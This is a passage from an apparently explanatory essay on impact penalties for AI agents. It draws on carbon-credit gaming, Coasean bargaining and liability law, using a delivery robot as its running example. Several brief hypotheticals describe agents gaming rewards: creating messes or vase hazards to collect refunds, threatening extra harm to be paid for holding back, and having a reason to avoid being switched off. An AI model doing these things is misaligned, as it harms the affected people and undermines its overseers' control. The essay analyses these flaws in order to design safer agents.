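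Software is easier in this respect because it often keeps a record of every change. Suppose a language-model agent has to fix a bug and starts a temporary server to test the fix. The designer can exempt the fix from the penalty, charge a deposit for the server and refund it when the agent shuts the server down. A penalty on every difference from the original system would instead reward the agent for removing the fix once the tests had passed. The refund should apply only to servers that the agent started, since otherwise the agent has a reason to delete other people's servers.

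### Creating waste in order to destroy it

Carbon markets provide large-scale evidence of what happens when a refund has no matching deposit. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, let developed countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the atmosphere.

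One such gas was HFC-23, a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In *The CDM*, Wara (2008) calculated how this affected a factory that made one more kilogram of refrigerant.

- HFC-23 produced: 0.03 kg
- Carbon dioxide equivalent: 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 kg, or 0.351 credits
- Value at €10 a credit: €3.51
- Cost of destroying the HFC-23: €0.09
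- Gain from the credits: 3.51 − 0.09 = €3.42

The refrigerant sold for about €1.60 a kilogram, so the factory could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. If making a kilogram of refrigerant cost less than €3.42, the factory could have profited even by giving it away.

The credits also discouraged factories from reducing their waste. The chemical company DuPont had cut its waste to as little as 1.3% of refrigerant output at its American plant, while factories in developing countries reported between 2% and 4%. At €10 a credit, a factory that cut its waste from 3% to 1.3% would have lost about €2 in credits per kilogram of refrigerant.

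A deposit would have removed these incentives. If the factory had paid €3.51 for creating the waste and got that money back for destroying it, it would have spent 9 cents on destruction for each kilogram of refrigerant and earned nothing from credits. A payment that covered only the 9 cents would also have worked. Wara estimated that destroying all the HFC-23 from developing countries would cost about $31 million a year, and that buyers would probably pay between €250 million and €750 million for a year's worth of credits. His earlier commentary, *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007), put the cost of the equipment at $100 million, compared with $6 billion in credits, according to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*.

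The scheme's officials saw the danger, so they admitted only existing factories with at least three years of production data from between 2000 and 2004, and capped waste at 3% of refrigerant output in those data. The 19 participating factories averaged 2.99%. Their production grew by 50% during the years that set their baselines, while analysts had predicted 33%. Wara called this evidence circumstantial, because nobody outside the factories could tell whether they had expanded for the credits or to meet demand. China also imposed a 65% tax on revenue from HFC-23 credits, but Wara calculated that making the gas for the credits alone would again be profitable at credit prices above €15.

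Stronger evidence came later from Lambert Schneider's article *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, which found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than in periods when they could. Demand for refrigerant alone would not explain this difference.

Schneider and Anja Kollmuss then studied Russian factories under Joint Implementation, a similar scheme for projects in developed countries. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes their findings, published in 2015. One factory made sulphur hexafluoride, or SF6, for electrical equipment and earned credits for destroying the waste SF6. This waste was 2% of useful output before the factory could earn credits and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Waste at the Russian factories rose without a matching rise in useful output. Schneider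 estimated that the factories received 28 to 33 million extra credits. Credits were worth over €20 each in 2008 but later fell below €1. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and increased their gas production.

*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) examined whether credits matched reductions, and is more favourable to the CDM projects. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, some factories received too many credits because they had increased production while their baselines were being set, but others received too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the scheme's effect on total emissions was better than its critics feared. But this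 doesn't contradict the evidence that factories responded to the incentive, and errors that cancel out across agents are of little help to the designer of a single agent.

### Would it have happened anyway, and will it last?

Carbon credits must meet two further conditions that also apply to refunds for an agent. The emissions reduction must be additional, meaning it would not have happened without the payment, and it must be permanent.

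Additionality is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Wara describes large gas-fired power stations in China that applied for credits on the grounds that they were cleaner than coal. The state owned or regulated most of the industry and was already promoting gas, so officials could hardly tell which stations needed the credits to go ahead. He called credits for projects that needed no help "anyway credits". In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits were unlikely to represent additional reductions. As a result, global emissions may have been about 600 million tonnes higher than if countries had met their targets at home.

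Credits for destroying HFC-23 show that an offset can meet the additionality condition without doing any good. Few factories in developing countries would have destroyed the gas without the credits, so its destruction was additional. But factories also produced some of the gas only because they could earn credits for destroying it.

The right refund for the delivery robot depends on whether somebody else would have moved the crate. Suppose a caretaker clears the corridor at the end of the fourth hour. The crate then does only 8 dollars of harm, and removing it at the start of that hour prevents 2 dollars of harm. With a refund of 14 dollars, the robot would give up 5 dollars' worth of deliveries to save the residents 2 dollars. The deposit should be 8 dollars and the refund 2, but the designer needs to know about the caretaker to get either figure right. Choosing a refund therefore requires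 the same kind of prediction as choosing a baseline.

Permanence matters most for projects that store carbon. A landowner who has earned credits for planting a forest may later cut it down, or the forest may burn. Carbon programmes have dealt with this risk by issuing credits that expire or by keeping some credits in reserve to cover losses.

A robot could exploit the same weakness by removing the crate, collecting 14 dollars and putting it back an hour later. Charging a new deposit whenever the harm returns would fix this. At the start of the fifth hour, six hours remain, so the new deposit would be 12 dollars. The robot would keep 2 dollars for the harm it prevented during the hour the corridor was clear, but moving the crate twice would have cost it more than that.

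Some repairs last only as long as somebody keeps working on them. Destroying HFC-23 is permanent, but the factory keeps producing more, so the destruction has to continue. Öko-Institut's *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects* (2014) warned that weak demand for credits after 2012 put projects at risk of shutting down, especially those with no income other than credits. If the delivery robot had to hold a broken fire door shut, a single refund for closing it would give the robot no reason to stay. The designer would have to reward it for each minute it held the door, which would again give it a reason to avoid being switched off, so it would usually be better to reward mending the latch.

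### Which penalties pay for making a mess

A designer can test a penalty for the HFC-23 flaw by adding up what the agent pays and receives when it causes harm and then repairs it. The next table does this for 10 units of harm, assuming the measure detects all of it and leaving out the cost of the work.

| Rule | Causing the harm | Repairing it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline | −10 | 0 | −10 |
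| AUP, stepwise baseline | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Deposit and refund | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Payment for repair only | 0 | +10 | +10 |

Relative reachability and AUP never pay the agent for an improvement, so they don't have the flaw. The deposit and refund cancel out however often the agent goes round the cycle. If H is the harm still to come when the agent does nothing more, the charge for an action is

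λ × (H after the action − H before it)

Over a whole task, these charges cancel except for the difference between H at the end and H at the start. An agent that makes a mess and then clears it up therefore earns no net refund. The approach in *Be Considerate* offers similar protection because it evaluates only the final state of the task.

The flaw appears when a design rewards repair but doesn't charge for all of the damage. A task reward for each repair can cause this. If a robot earns 5 dollars for every spill it mops up, and spilling a drink costs it less than that, it has a reason to carry drinks and spill them. The same problem arises when an agent can raise its baseline in advance. The robot whose allowance depended on its trips in the previous hour could do this, and the factories may have done it by increasing production in the years that set their baselines.

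A short rollout can also create the flaw if the design rewards gains. Krakovna and colleagues noted that comparing outcomes at a single future step misses effects that arrive later. Suppose the rollout covers nine steps, and the agent puts a vase on a belt that will carry it over the edge in fifteen. The agent receives no penalty at first. Seven steps later, the fall is within range, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, even though it was never penalized for putting it there. It can then put the vase back at the start of the belt.

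The safest rule is to keep an account for each harm and never refund more than the agent has been charged for it. This would have prevented the HFC-23 problem, since the factories had paid nothing for producing the gas. An agent would also gain nothing by threatening harm and then collecting a refund for holding back, as long as the account includes harm done through other programs it controls. The drawback is that the agent receives no bounty for solving problems it didn't cause, such as clearing somebody else's boxes from the stairwell.

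When there are several robots, the refund for each harm should go to whichever robot repairs it. If one robot leaves a crate in the corridor and a second passes it every hour, the second may be able to remove it with much less effort. If only the robot that paid the deposit could get the refund, the second would have no incentive to remove the crate, and it would stay there. Bottle deposits avoid this problem because the shop pays anyone who brings the bottle back. The fleet still can't profit from leaving crates around, because each refund comes out of a deposit that one of its robots has already paid.

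## Letting the affected parties bargain

The methods described so far need somebody to estimate the harm or set a limit on it. Coase's alternative was to let the people concerned make a deal. The residents know what a quiet corridor is worth to them and the operator knows what a delivery is worth to him, so if they can agree on a number of trips, the designer doesn't need to know either value.

### Cattle, crops and a fence

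In Coase's cattle example, a fence around the farmer's land costs $9 a year, and four steers would destroy $10 worth of crops. A cattle-raiser who is liable for the damage and wants four steers will therefore build the fence.

Sometimes the farmer can prevent the damage most cheaply. Suppose a piece of land yields crops worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, the cattle do $3 worth of damage there, and the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for it. The cattle-raiser would pay up to $3 for the farmer to leave the land bare, and the farmer would accept anything above the $2 he earns by planting it. If they didn't bargain, the farmer would keep planting and the cattle would keep damaging the crops. This illustrates Coase's point that harm is reciprocal, since both parties contribute to the damage and either may be the one who can avoid it more cheaply.

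Coase wrote no equations, and it was George Stigler who named the "Coase theorem", in 1966. As Deryugina and colleagues state it, people with clear rights and no bargaining costs can reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off, and the outcome is the same whoever holds the right. The formal proof they present rests on five conditions:

- Paying or receiving money does not change how much people mind the harm.
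- Each side knows the other's preferences.
- Both sides pursue their own interests.
- People value quiet equally whether or not they already have a right to it.
- Striking the deal costs nothing.

Courts also have to enforce the deal if one side breaks it.

### Six trips under either right

The proof is short enough to follow in the apartment building. Let V(x) be the value of x trips to the operator and H(x) the harm to the residents. Suppose the residents have a right to quiet and make the operator a final offer. He will pay at most V(x) for permission to make x trips, so they ask for that amount and end up with

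V(x) − H(x)

If the operator has a right to make as many trips as he likes, he starts at ten trips, which are worth 50 dollars to him. The residents then have to pay him 50 − V(x) to come down to x trips, and they end up with

V(x) − H(x) − 50

Both expressions are highest at six trips. As with a baseline, the right changes only the constant.

The residents usually won't be able to dictate terms. The next table shows the amounts in dollars an hour if the two sides split the gain from the deal evenly.

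| | Residents have a right to quiet | Operator has a right to run the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trips without a deal | 0 | 10 |
| Trips with a deal | 6 | 6 |
| Who pays | Operator | Residents |
| Payments both would accept | 24 to 42 | 8 to 16 |
| Payment with an even split | 33 | 12 |
| Operator ends up with | 9 | 54 |
| Residents end up with | 9 | −36 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |

The theorem is about the total, but the residents will care much more about whether they gain 9 dollars an hour or lose 36.

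Whichever side holds the right, some disturbance remains. "Externality", a 1962 article by the economists James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine, argues that this isn't a failure. The residents would pay at most 4 dollars to stop the sixth trip, and the operator wouldn't accept, because the trip is worth more than that to him. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, explains their distinction as a test of whether a payment would change anyone's conduct or only move money from one person to another.

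### What the residents know

A designer who sets λ at 4 has to find out when the harm per trip changes. Suppose a family with a new baby moves in, and the harm rises to 6 dollars a trip. With λ still at 4, the robot makes six trips an hour, for a net benefit of 42 − 36 = 6 dollars. Residents who can renegotiate will bring it down to four trips, for a net benefit of 32 − 24 = 8 dollars.

The affected parties may also know of remedies that the robot's designers didn't think of. In the original example, suppose the residents can shut an inner door. This makes their rooms stuffy, which costs them 5 dollars an hour, but it cuts the harm from each trip from 4 dollars to 1. If they shut the door and λ stays at 4, the robot still makes six trips, and the net benefit is 42 − 6 − 5 = 31 dollars. In a bargain, they can offer to keep the door shut in return for a share of the benefit from extra deliveries.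 The robot then makes nine trips, and the net benefit rises to 49.50 − 9 − 5 = 35.50 dollars.

But a deal can leave things out just as a reward can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete but has no exception for a hurricane that destroys the crop. They argue that contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons, such as that no one can think of everything. An agreement on six trips an hour, for example, might not mention speed, so the operator could make the robot faster and louder.

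Bargaining doesn't remove the specification problem, but it makes gaps in an agreement easier to repair. The parties can renegotiate, and a court can fill a gap with what custom or law implies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can draw on the same customs and laws when their instructions don't cover a situation.

### Charging and bargaining at once

Using a penalty and letting the residents bargain as well makes the robot cut back too much. Buchanan and Stubblebine showed this for a tax on one party when the two parties can still trade. Suppose the robot is charged 4 dollars a trip, and the residents then offer it another 4 dollars for each trip it gives up. Each trip now costs the robot 8 dollars, 4 in the charge and 4 in lost payments, so it stops at two trips.

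| λ | Trips after bargaining | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 17.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 |

With λ at 4, the penalty no longer has any benefit, because the building already got 10 dollars an hour when the robot made ten trips without any charge.

With an impact penalty, the result depends on who does the bargaining. The penalty isn't charged to the operator, so he compares the residents' offer with what the deliveries are worth to him and refuses to give up the sixth trip for 4 dollars. But if the robot negotiates for him and treats a dollar of income like a dollar of task reward, it gives up four trips for 16 dollars, although they were worth 24 to him. A designer who lets an agent make deals should therefore have it judge offers by the task reward alone.

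That remedy isn't available with a real tax, because the operator bears the tax too. Buchanan and Stubblebine proposed taxing both sides, so that the residents would also have to account for what their demands cost the operator. Another option is to pay the tax to the residents. Each trip then brings them the 4 dollars it costs them, so they have no reason to pay the operator to make fewer trips.

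A charge and a bargain work together when they cover different people. Suppose 3 dollars of the harm falls on residents and 1 dollar on visitors, who never come to a meeting. If the charge covers the harm to visitors, with λ at 1, and the robot's owner bargains with the residents over the harm to them, the robot makes six trips.

### Learning agents that make contracts

Computer scientists have built versions of Coase's bargain for agents that learn by trial and error. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022; journal version under the same title, Haupt, Christoffersen et al., 2024), one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or reject it. The contract is a rule that moves reward from one agent to another when certain things happen, and it binds everyone who has accepted it. For example, the residents' agent could propose to transfer reward to the robot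 for every trip fewer than ten.

The paper's theorem applies to games in which every agent can see the whole state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, they maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing its plan at any point in the game. The researchers also trained agents in groups of two, four and eight, running each experiment five times, and found that learning algorithms could reach good outcomes with contracts. They present the gains in charts, which makes them hard to quantify.

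One drawback of the theorem is that the agent making the proposal keeps the whole gain, because the others will accept anything that leaves them no worse off. If the residents of the apartment building proposed the deal, an operator with a right to run his robot would end up with 50 dollars, the same as without a deal, and the residents with −32. Another drawback is that the guarantee may fail if several agents can make proposals. The contracts need no outside enforcement in the simulation, which transfers the reward automatically.

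Agents in these games can work out what a contract is worth to them. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who at first know neither their own payoffs nor each other's. An upstream player repeatedly picks one of several actions and learns from the results. Its choice also affects a downstream player, who picks an action too. Without payments between them, each can learn to do as well as possible for itself while their total loss, compared with the best joint choice, grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

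Scheid and colleagues then let the downstream player offer money for a particular action. Their method, BELGIC, has two phases:

1. For each action, the downstream player offers the same payment many times and counts the refusals. If the upstream player mostly refuses, she raises the offer, and otherwise she lowers it. Each batch of offers roughly halves the range in which the lowest acceptable price can lie.
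2. She then treats these prices as costs and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the best combination of actions.

When both sides use a standard algorithm, the total loss over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4) × log T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

Scheid and colleagues tested BELGIC in a simulation with two firms, ten production levels and five million rounds. The upstream firm's side effect was beneficial, so the downstream firm paid for more of it. The upstream firm's own best level was 5, the best joint level was 8, and they report that BELGIC moved the firm towards 8. The guarantee does little to explain this result, because under the settings it relies on, the first phase could take up to 6.3 million rounds, longer than the whole simulation. If each round were an hour in the apartment building, five million rounds would take about 570 years.

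BELGIC also assumes that the upstream player accepts good offers. A cleverer player would turn some down during the first phase to make the downstream player believe its price was higher.

### Asking first

A robot can get some of the benefit of a bargain by asking before it changes something. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a method for this in 2018. Their robot knows that it may change some features of its surroundings and must not change others. It is unsure about the rest, and leaves them alone unless someone tells it that it may change them. It can ask only a few questions, so it picks the ones that most reduce how far its plan could fall short of the best permitted plan.

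Asking is worthwhile when the answer might change what the robot does. Suppose a shortcut would save the operator 3 dollars, but there is a 20% chance that it costs a resident 10 dollars and an 80% chance that nobody minds. The expected harm is 2 dollars, so a robot with a well-chosen penalty takes the shortcut, for an expected net benefit of 1 dollar. If it asks first, it takes the shortcut only when nobody minds, for an expected benefit of 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 dollars before counting the resident's time. It should therefore ask if the question takes up less than 1.40 dollars' worth of that time.

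However, if the robot had to ask the residents' permission for each trip, and they could refuse without giving anything up, they would refuse every time. The robot would make no trips, and the 18 dollars of net benefit would be lost. The residents have a reason to agree to six trips only if the operator can offer them something in return.

It also matters whom the robot asks. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, the robot asks its user. That protects a user who forgot to mention the vase, but it doesn't protect residents from a user who doesn't mind disturbing them, because that user will tell the robot to go ahead.

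### Would AI agents make bargaining cheap?

The residents and the operator should negotiate only if a deal would save more than it costs to reach. If λ would otherwise be wrong by 2 dollars, the penalty produces an outcome 2 dollars an hour worse than the best one, so negotiating must cost less than 2 dollars an hour. Few people would attend a weekly meeting about a delivery robot to save that amount.

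In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents could sharply reduce the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating and enforcing contracts. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, applied the idea to externalities in a 2025 essay on Coasean bargaining. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them, so people could make deals over nuisances that are too small to be worth discussing today. In the apartment building, a resident's agent could sell her neighbors the right to make noise for an hour while she was out, and buy an hour of quiet before an exam.

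This would remove a real obstacle but leave others. Deryugina and colleagues reviewed prominent American court cases and found that the parties often disagreed about whether the polluter had a right to pollute. AI agents could exchange offers quickly and still disagree about that. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems, such as congestion when agents can send messages for almost nothing.

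Private information is harder to deal with. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether they should trade, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade exactly when they should. Each has a reason to misstate their valuation to get a better price, so some trades that would benefit both don't happen. The theorem holds even if communication is free.

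Suppose the robot could make one late-night trip. The trip is worth between 0 and 8 dollars to the operator and does the residents between 0 and 8 dollars of harm, with every amount equally likely. Each side knows only its own figure. Under the best possible procedure, the trip goes ahead only if its value exceeds the harm by at least 2 dollars.

| Arrangement | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Trip always goes ahead | 0 |
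| λ = 4, the average harm | 1.00 |
| Best possible bargaining | 1.13 |
| Both figures known to everyone | 1.33 |

Bargaining still beats the penalty, but only by about 13 cents a night, before counting the cost of negotiating. An AI agent that knew a resident's preferences perfectly would not solve the problem, because the resident would want it to exaggerate them.

Laboratory tests are more encouraging, at least when participants are well informed. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, described by Deryugina and colleagues, one participant had the right to choose how much everybody earned, and the others could pay that person to choose differently. When everyone knew the payoffs, 89.5% of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when participants had limited information or two of them shared the right. Later reviews found that bargaining also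 tends to fail when one side knows more than the other or when making a deal is expensive.

### Free riders and holdouts

The apartment building has so far counted as one party. Suppose instead that it has eight households, each of which loses 50 cents a trip, and that the operator has the right to run the robot. If every household offers him 50 cents for each trip he gives up, the offers add up to 4 dollars a trip. The robot then stops at six trips, and each household pays 2 dollars. If one household withdraws its offer, it saves those 2 dollars. The robot makes six and a half trips instead, and the extra half trip costs that household only 25 cents. Each household is therefore tempted to let its neighbours pay.

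Giving the residents the right to quiet causes the opposite problem, because the operator now needs all eight households to agree. Six trips cost each household 3 dollars, but each knows that its refusal would stop the robot, so it may hold out for more. If each demands 6 dollars, the total is 48 dollars, which is more than the 42 dollars the deliveries are worth, so the operator gives them up.

Deryugina and colleagues discuss a 2016 proof by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva confirming that the Coase theorem generally fails with more than two parties, although bargaining can still improve outcomes. In studies of American oil fields, four or five companies sharing a field could negotiate an agreement, ten to twelve could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could not agree at all.

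Larger bargains usually work because one organisation acts for many people or makes separate deals with each of them. The mineral-water company Vittel wanted farmers near its spring to use less fertiliser, so it negotiated long-term contracts with 26 of them. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its power plant. A residents' association could bargain for the households in the apartment building. But it would have to find out how much each household minds the noise, and households may exaggerate if somebody else will pay.

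Bargaining can also be the only remedy available. No authority can tax one country for polluting another, so in 1972 France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland agreed to compensate a French potash mine for dumping less salt in the Rhine. The Netherlands, which is downstream, paid 34% of the cost. The talks were so difficult that the Dutch government once recalled its ambassador from Paris.

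### Absence and poverty

A person who doesn't know about the harm can't make an offer. This applies to the visitor in the corridor, next year's tenant, and many people affected by software agents. Someone whose booking disappears because an assistant rearranged a calendar may never learn what happened. If the people left out of the bargaining bear only a small share of the harm, their absence does little damage. Without a charge for the visitors, for example, the robot would make seven trips instead of six, and the net benefit would fall by only 50 cents an hour. But if they bear most of the harm, those who do bargain may agree on something worse than having no robot.

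Poverty distorts a bargain even when everyone is present. Suppose the residents would want 4 dollars to put up with a trip but can afford only 1 dollar to prevent one. The robot then makes six trips if the residents have the right to quiet, and nine if the operator has the right to make noise. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that money doesn't affect how much people mind the harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly note that even a perfect market maximises a measure of welfare that gives little weight to people who start with little.

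A penalty avoids this problem if the designer bases it on the compensation the residents would accept. A designer who expects to disturb poor people is therefore safer giving them the right to quiet from the start than waiting for them to offer to pay for it.

### Threats

If people will pay an agent to do less harm, the agent may gain by threatening to do more. Suppose the operator has the right to run his robot and announces that it will make twenty trips an hour, half of them pointless. The residents would lose 80 dollars, so they would pay up to 56 dollars to reduce the number of trips to six. Without the threat, they would have paid at most 16 dollars.

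Coase accepted that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to get more money from the farmer, but he called such moves preliminaries that would not change the final size of the herd. In the apartment building, too, the parties would settle on six trips if they reached a deal. But if the talks failed, the operator would have to carry out the threat or back down. Twenty trips are worth nothing to him, while ten are worth 50 dollars, so the residents might well refuse to pay, expecting him to back down. They could be less sure about a robot whose program commits it to carry out its threats. A learning agent that earned money by holding back could also discover the tactic without anyone intending it, much as factories found it profitable to make a gas so that they could destroy it.

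The affected people can use the same tactic. Coase described a strip of land where crops cost $11 to grow and sell for $10, so nobody would normally plant it. But if cattle cross the strip and the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, the farmer can plant it at a loss of $1 and leave the cattle-raiser with a bill of $10, which pressures him to pay the farmer not to plant. A resident could do much the same by moving her desk next to the corridor.

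One rule against both tactics bases payments on what each side would have done if the other had not been there. The operator could then ask to be paid for cutting trips below ten, but not for cutting them from twenty to ten, and the resident could not claim for the desk. Somebody still has to judge what each side would have done. When the agent is the newcomer, it is simpler to give the right to the people who were there first, because the agent then earns nothing by refraining from harm.

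### Signs that bargaining is feasible

A designer can leave a side effect to bargaining with some confidence if most of these conditions hold:

- The people affected know what the agent is doing and can reach its operator before it does serious harm.
- There are only a few of them, or they have an organisation that can speak for all of them.
- Both sides accept the same starting point, such as a right to quiet after ten at night.
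- Each side can check whether the other is keeping the deal.
- A better outcome is worth more than the time the parties spend reaching it.
- The people affected can afford to refuse a bad offer.
- Neither side can cheaply increase the harm in order to be paid for reducing it.
- No penalty or tax already covers the same harm.

An apartment building with a residents' association and a robot that logs its trips could meet all eight conditions. An assistant that messages thousands of strangers would fail nearly all of them, so its designer would do better to set a penalty or a limit in advance.

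## Charging for harm after it happens

Under an impact penalty, the agent loses reward for the harm or change that a model predicts, while under liability somebody pays for harm that has happened. Suppose the residents' loss of 4 dollars a trip comes entirely from accidents. One trip in a hundred breaks something worth 400 dollars, and the rest do no harm. An impact penalty takes 4 dollars of reward from the robot on every trip. Under liability for all harm, the operator pays nothing for most trips and 400 dollars after an accident. The average cost is the same, so an operator who doesn't mind risk will want six trips an hour either way.

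To set the penalty, the designer has to estimate how likely an accident is. Under liability, the operator has good reason to estimate the odds himself, and the court's assessment of the damage can be rough. Shavell (2005), in the survey *Liability for Accidents*, explains that damages equal to the average harm give the right incentives even if the actual harm varies. The court needs to be precise mainly when the person taking precautions can predict how much harm he might do. A driver usually can't, since he doesn't know whom he might hit.

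### Who gets the bill

An impact penalty is part of the agent's objective, but a person or a company has to pay damages. The payer might be the developer who trained the system, the deployer who put it to work or the user who gave it a task. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares software agents with human agents, people who act on somebody else's behalf. If a human agent has permission to spend $100 on a courier and spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. A software agent can't pay, so somebody else bears the cost of its mistakes. The paper's examples of such mistakes include a chatbot that offered a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed and a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43.

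Early writers on the economics of accidents looked for the "least-cost avoider", the party who could prevent the accident most cheaply. Shavell notes in his survey that this idea assumes one party's precautions are enough. With a software agent, preventing an accident may require the developer to change λ, the deployer to restrict what the agent can access, and the user to word the task more carefully.

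The victim also has to find out whom to charge. The law encourages human agents to disclose whom they are acting for, so that liability falls on the right party. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected disclosure and that developers should build it into their agents.

Liability, like a tax on the operator, affects an agent's behaviour only through the people who expect to pay. An operator who responds by setting λ to 4 shouldn't also subtract the damages from the robot's reward, because that would penalise the robot twice for each trip.

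### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less than due care, a standard the court sets. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Either rule can lead to the right precautions. If care costs x, the chance of an accident with that much care is p(x), and the harm is h, the best level of care is the one with the lowest total cost:

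total cost = x + p(x) × h

Suppose a precaution costs 5 dollars and cuts the chance of a 100-dollar accident from 10% to 2%.

- Without the precaution: 0.10 × 100 = 10
- With the precaution: 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7

Under strict liability, the operator pays for both the precaution and any harm, which averages 10 dollars without the precaution and 7 with it, so he takes it. Under negligence, if the court counts the precaution as due care, he pays an average of 10 dollars without it and 5 with it, so he still takes it. The victims then bear the remaining 2 dollars of expected harm.

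Negligence requires more information than strict liability, because the court has to know what the operator did and what he should have done. The standard can't include anything the court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks his mirror. Under strict liability, the driver still has a reason to check it, so strict liability covers precautions that nobody thought to list, as impact penalties were meant to do. Negligence can also lead to too much care if courts sometimes misjudge how careful people were. A driver who falls slightly short of the standard may owe the full harm instead of nothing, so drivers will tend to take more care than the standard requires.

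### Careful trips are free

Negligence resembles an impact penalty with careful conduct as the baseline and no charge for anyone who is at least that careful. (The match is closest if the court subtracts the harm that a careful person would have done. In the example, this lowers the careless operator's expected bill from 10 dollars to 8, which still exceeds the cost of the precaution.)

The weakness of this baseline is that careful people pay nothing for the accidents they still cause. Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that a careful driver has no reason to consider the risk that each extra mile poses to pedestrians, so he may go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability, he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the harm he expected to pay for.

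Suppose the delivery robot drives as carefully as it can, and each trip still does 4 dollars of harm. Under negligence, the operator never pays, so the robot makes ten trips an hour, the same as with no charge. The net benefit is 10 dollars, compared with 18 under strict liability.

The loss is smaller when care removes most of the harm, as in the earlier variation where driving slowly cost the operator 1 dollar a trip and cut the harm from 4 dollars to 1.

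| Rule | Speed | Trips | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Fast | 10 | 10 |
| Negligence, with slow driving as due care | Slow | 9 | 31.50 |
| Strict liability | Slow | 8 | 32 |

Here negligence costs only 50 cents an hour more than strict liability, so it would be a reasonable choice if strict liability were more expensive to administer. Chen's insurance contract for software agents has the same gap as negligence, because an agent that sticks to its safe defaults pays nothing, however often it acts.

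When a business isn't liable for some of the harm it causes, its prices don't reflect that harm. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents they still cause, so fares are too low and people take too many rides. An AI company that met the standard of care would likewise set its prices without counting the harm it still caused to strangers.

When the victims are customers, their choices can replace liability, but only if they know how risky each seller is. Shavell gives the example of diners who might get food poisoning. If they know each restaurant's risk, they avoid the dangerous ones, and restaurants take proper care even if nobody can sue. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen can't charge more for its meals, so none takes proper care. Users of AI agents are probably closer to the second situation, since few can compare the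 accident rates of rival products, and the people in the robot's corridor have no such choice because they aren't customers.

### Victims who could have moved the vase

A resident who is paid the full value of every broken vase has no reason to keep her vases out of the corridor. Courts can address this by refusing compensation to careless victims, a defence called contributory negligence. But this doesn't limit how often careful victims expose themselves to risk. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful the two sides were can fully solve the problem. Drivers and pedestrians will drive and walk the right amount only if each side bears the full loss from accidents, but damages can only divide that loss between them.

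An impact penalty avoids this problem because the robot loses reward equal to the whole harm and the residents receive nothing, so each side has a reason to take the whole harm into account. Shavell notes in his survey that making injurers pay the state would have the same effect. The lack of compensation is hard on the residents, but it gives them a reason to move the vase.

### What would have happened anyway

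A court normally holds someone liable only if the harm would not have occurred but for his conduct. If a surgeon makes a mistake and the patient dies, but the patient would have died anyway, the surgeon doesn't pay for the death. Shavell's survey expresses the idea as a difference:

harm caused = h(s, a) − h(s, r)

Here a is what the person did, r is a reference action, and s is the state of the world, including everything outside the person's control. If r is doing nothing, the comparison uses the inaction baseline. Because s is the same in both terms, the court makes the same-day comparison that Krakovna and colleagues wanted for agents.

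Limiting strict liability to harm the defendant caused prevents something like interference. A firm that had to pay for cancers its pollution didn't cause might spend too much on precautions or give up useful production. The starting-state baseline likewise gave the delivery robot a reason to unplug a builder's drill.

The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two robots each leave a crate in front of a fire exit, and either crate would block it. If one robot had left no crate, the other's would still have blocked the exit. Under the test, neither robot caused the blockage, so neither operator pays. Each robot's impact penalty is also zero if it is measured against an inaction baseline that holds the other robot's behaviour fixed.

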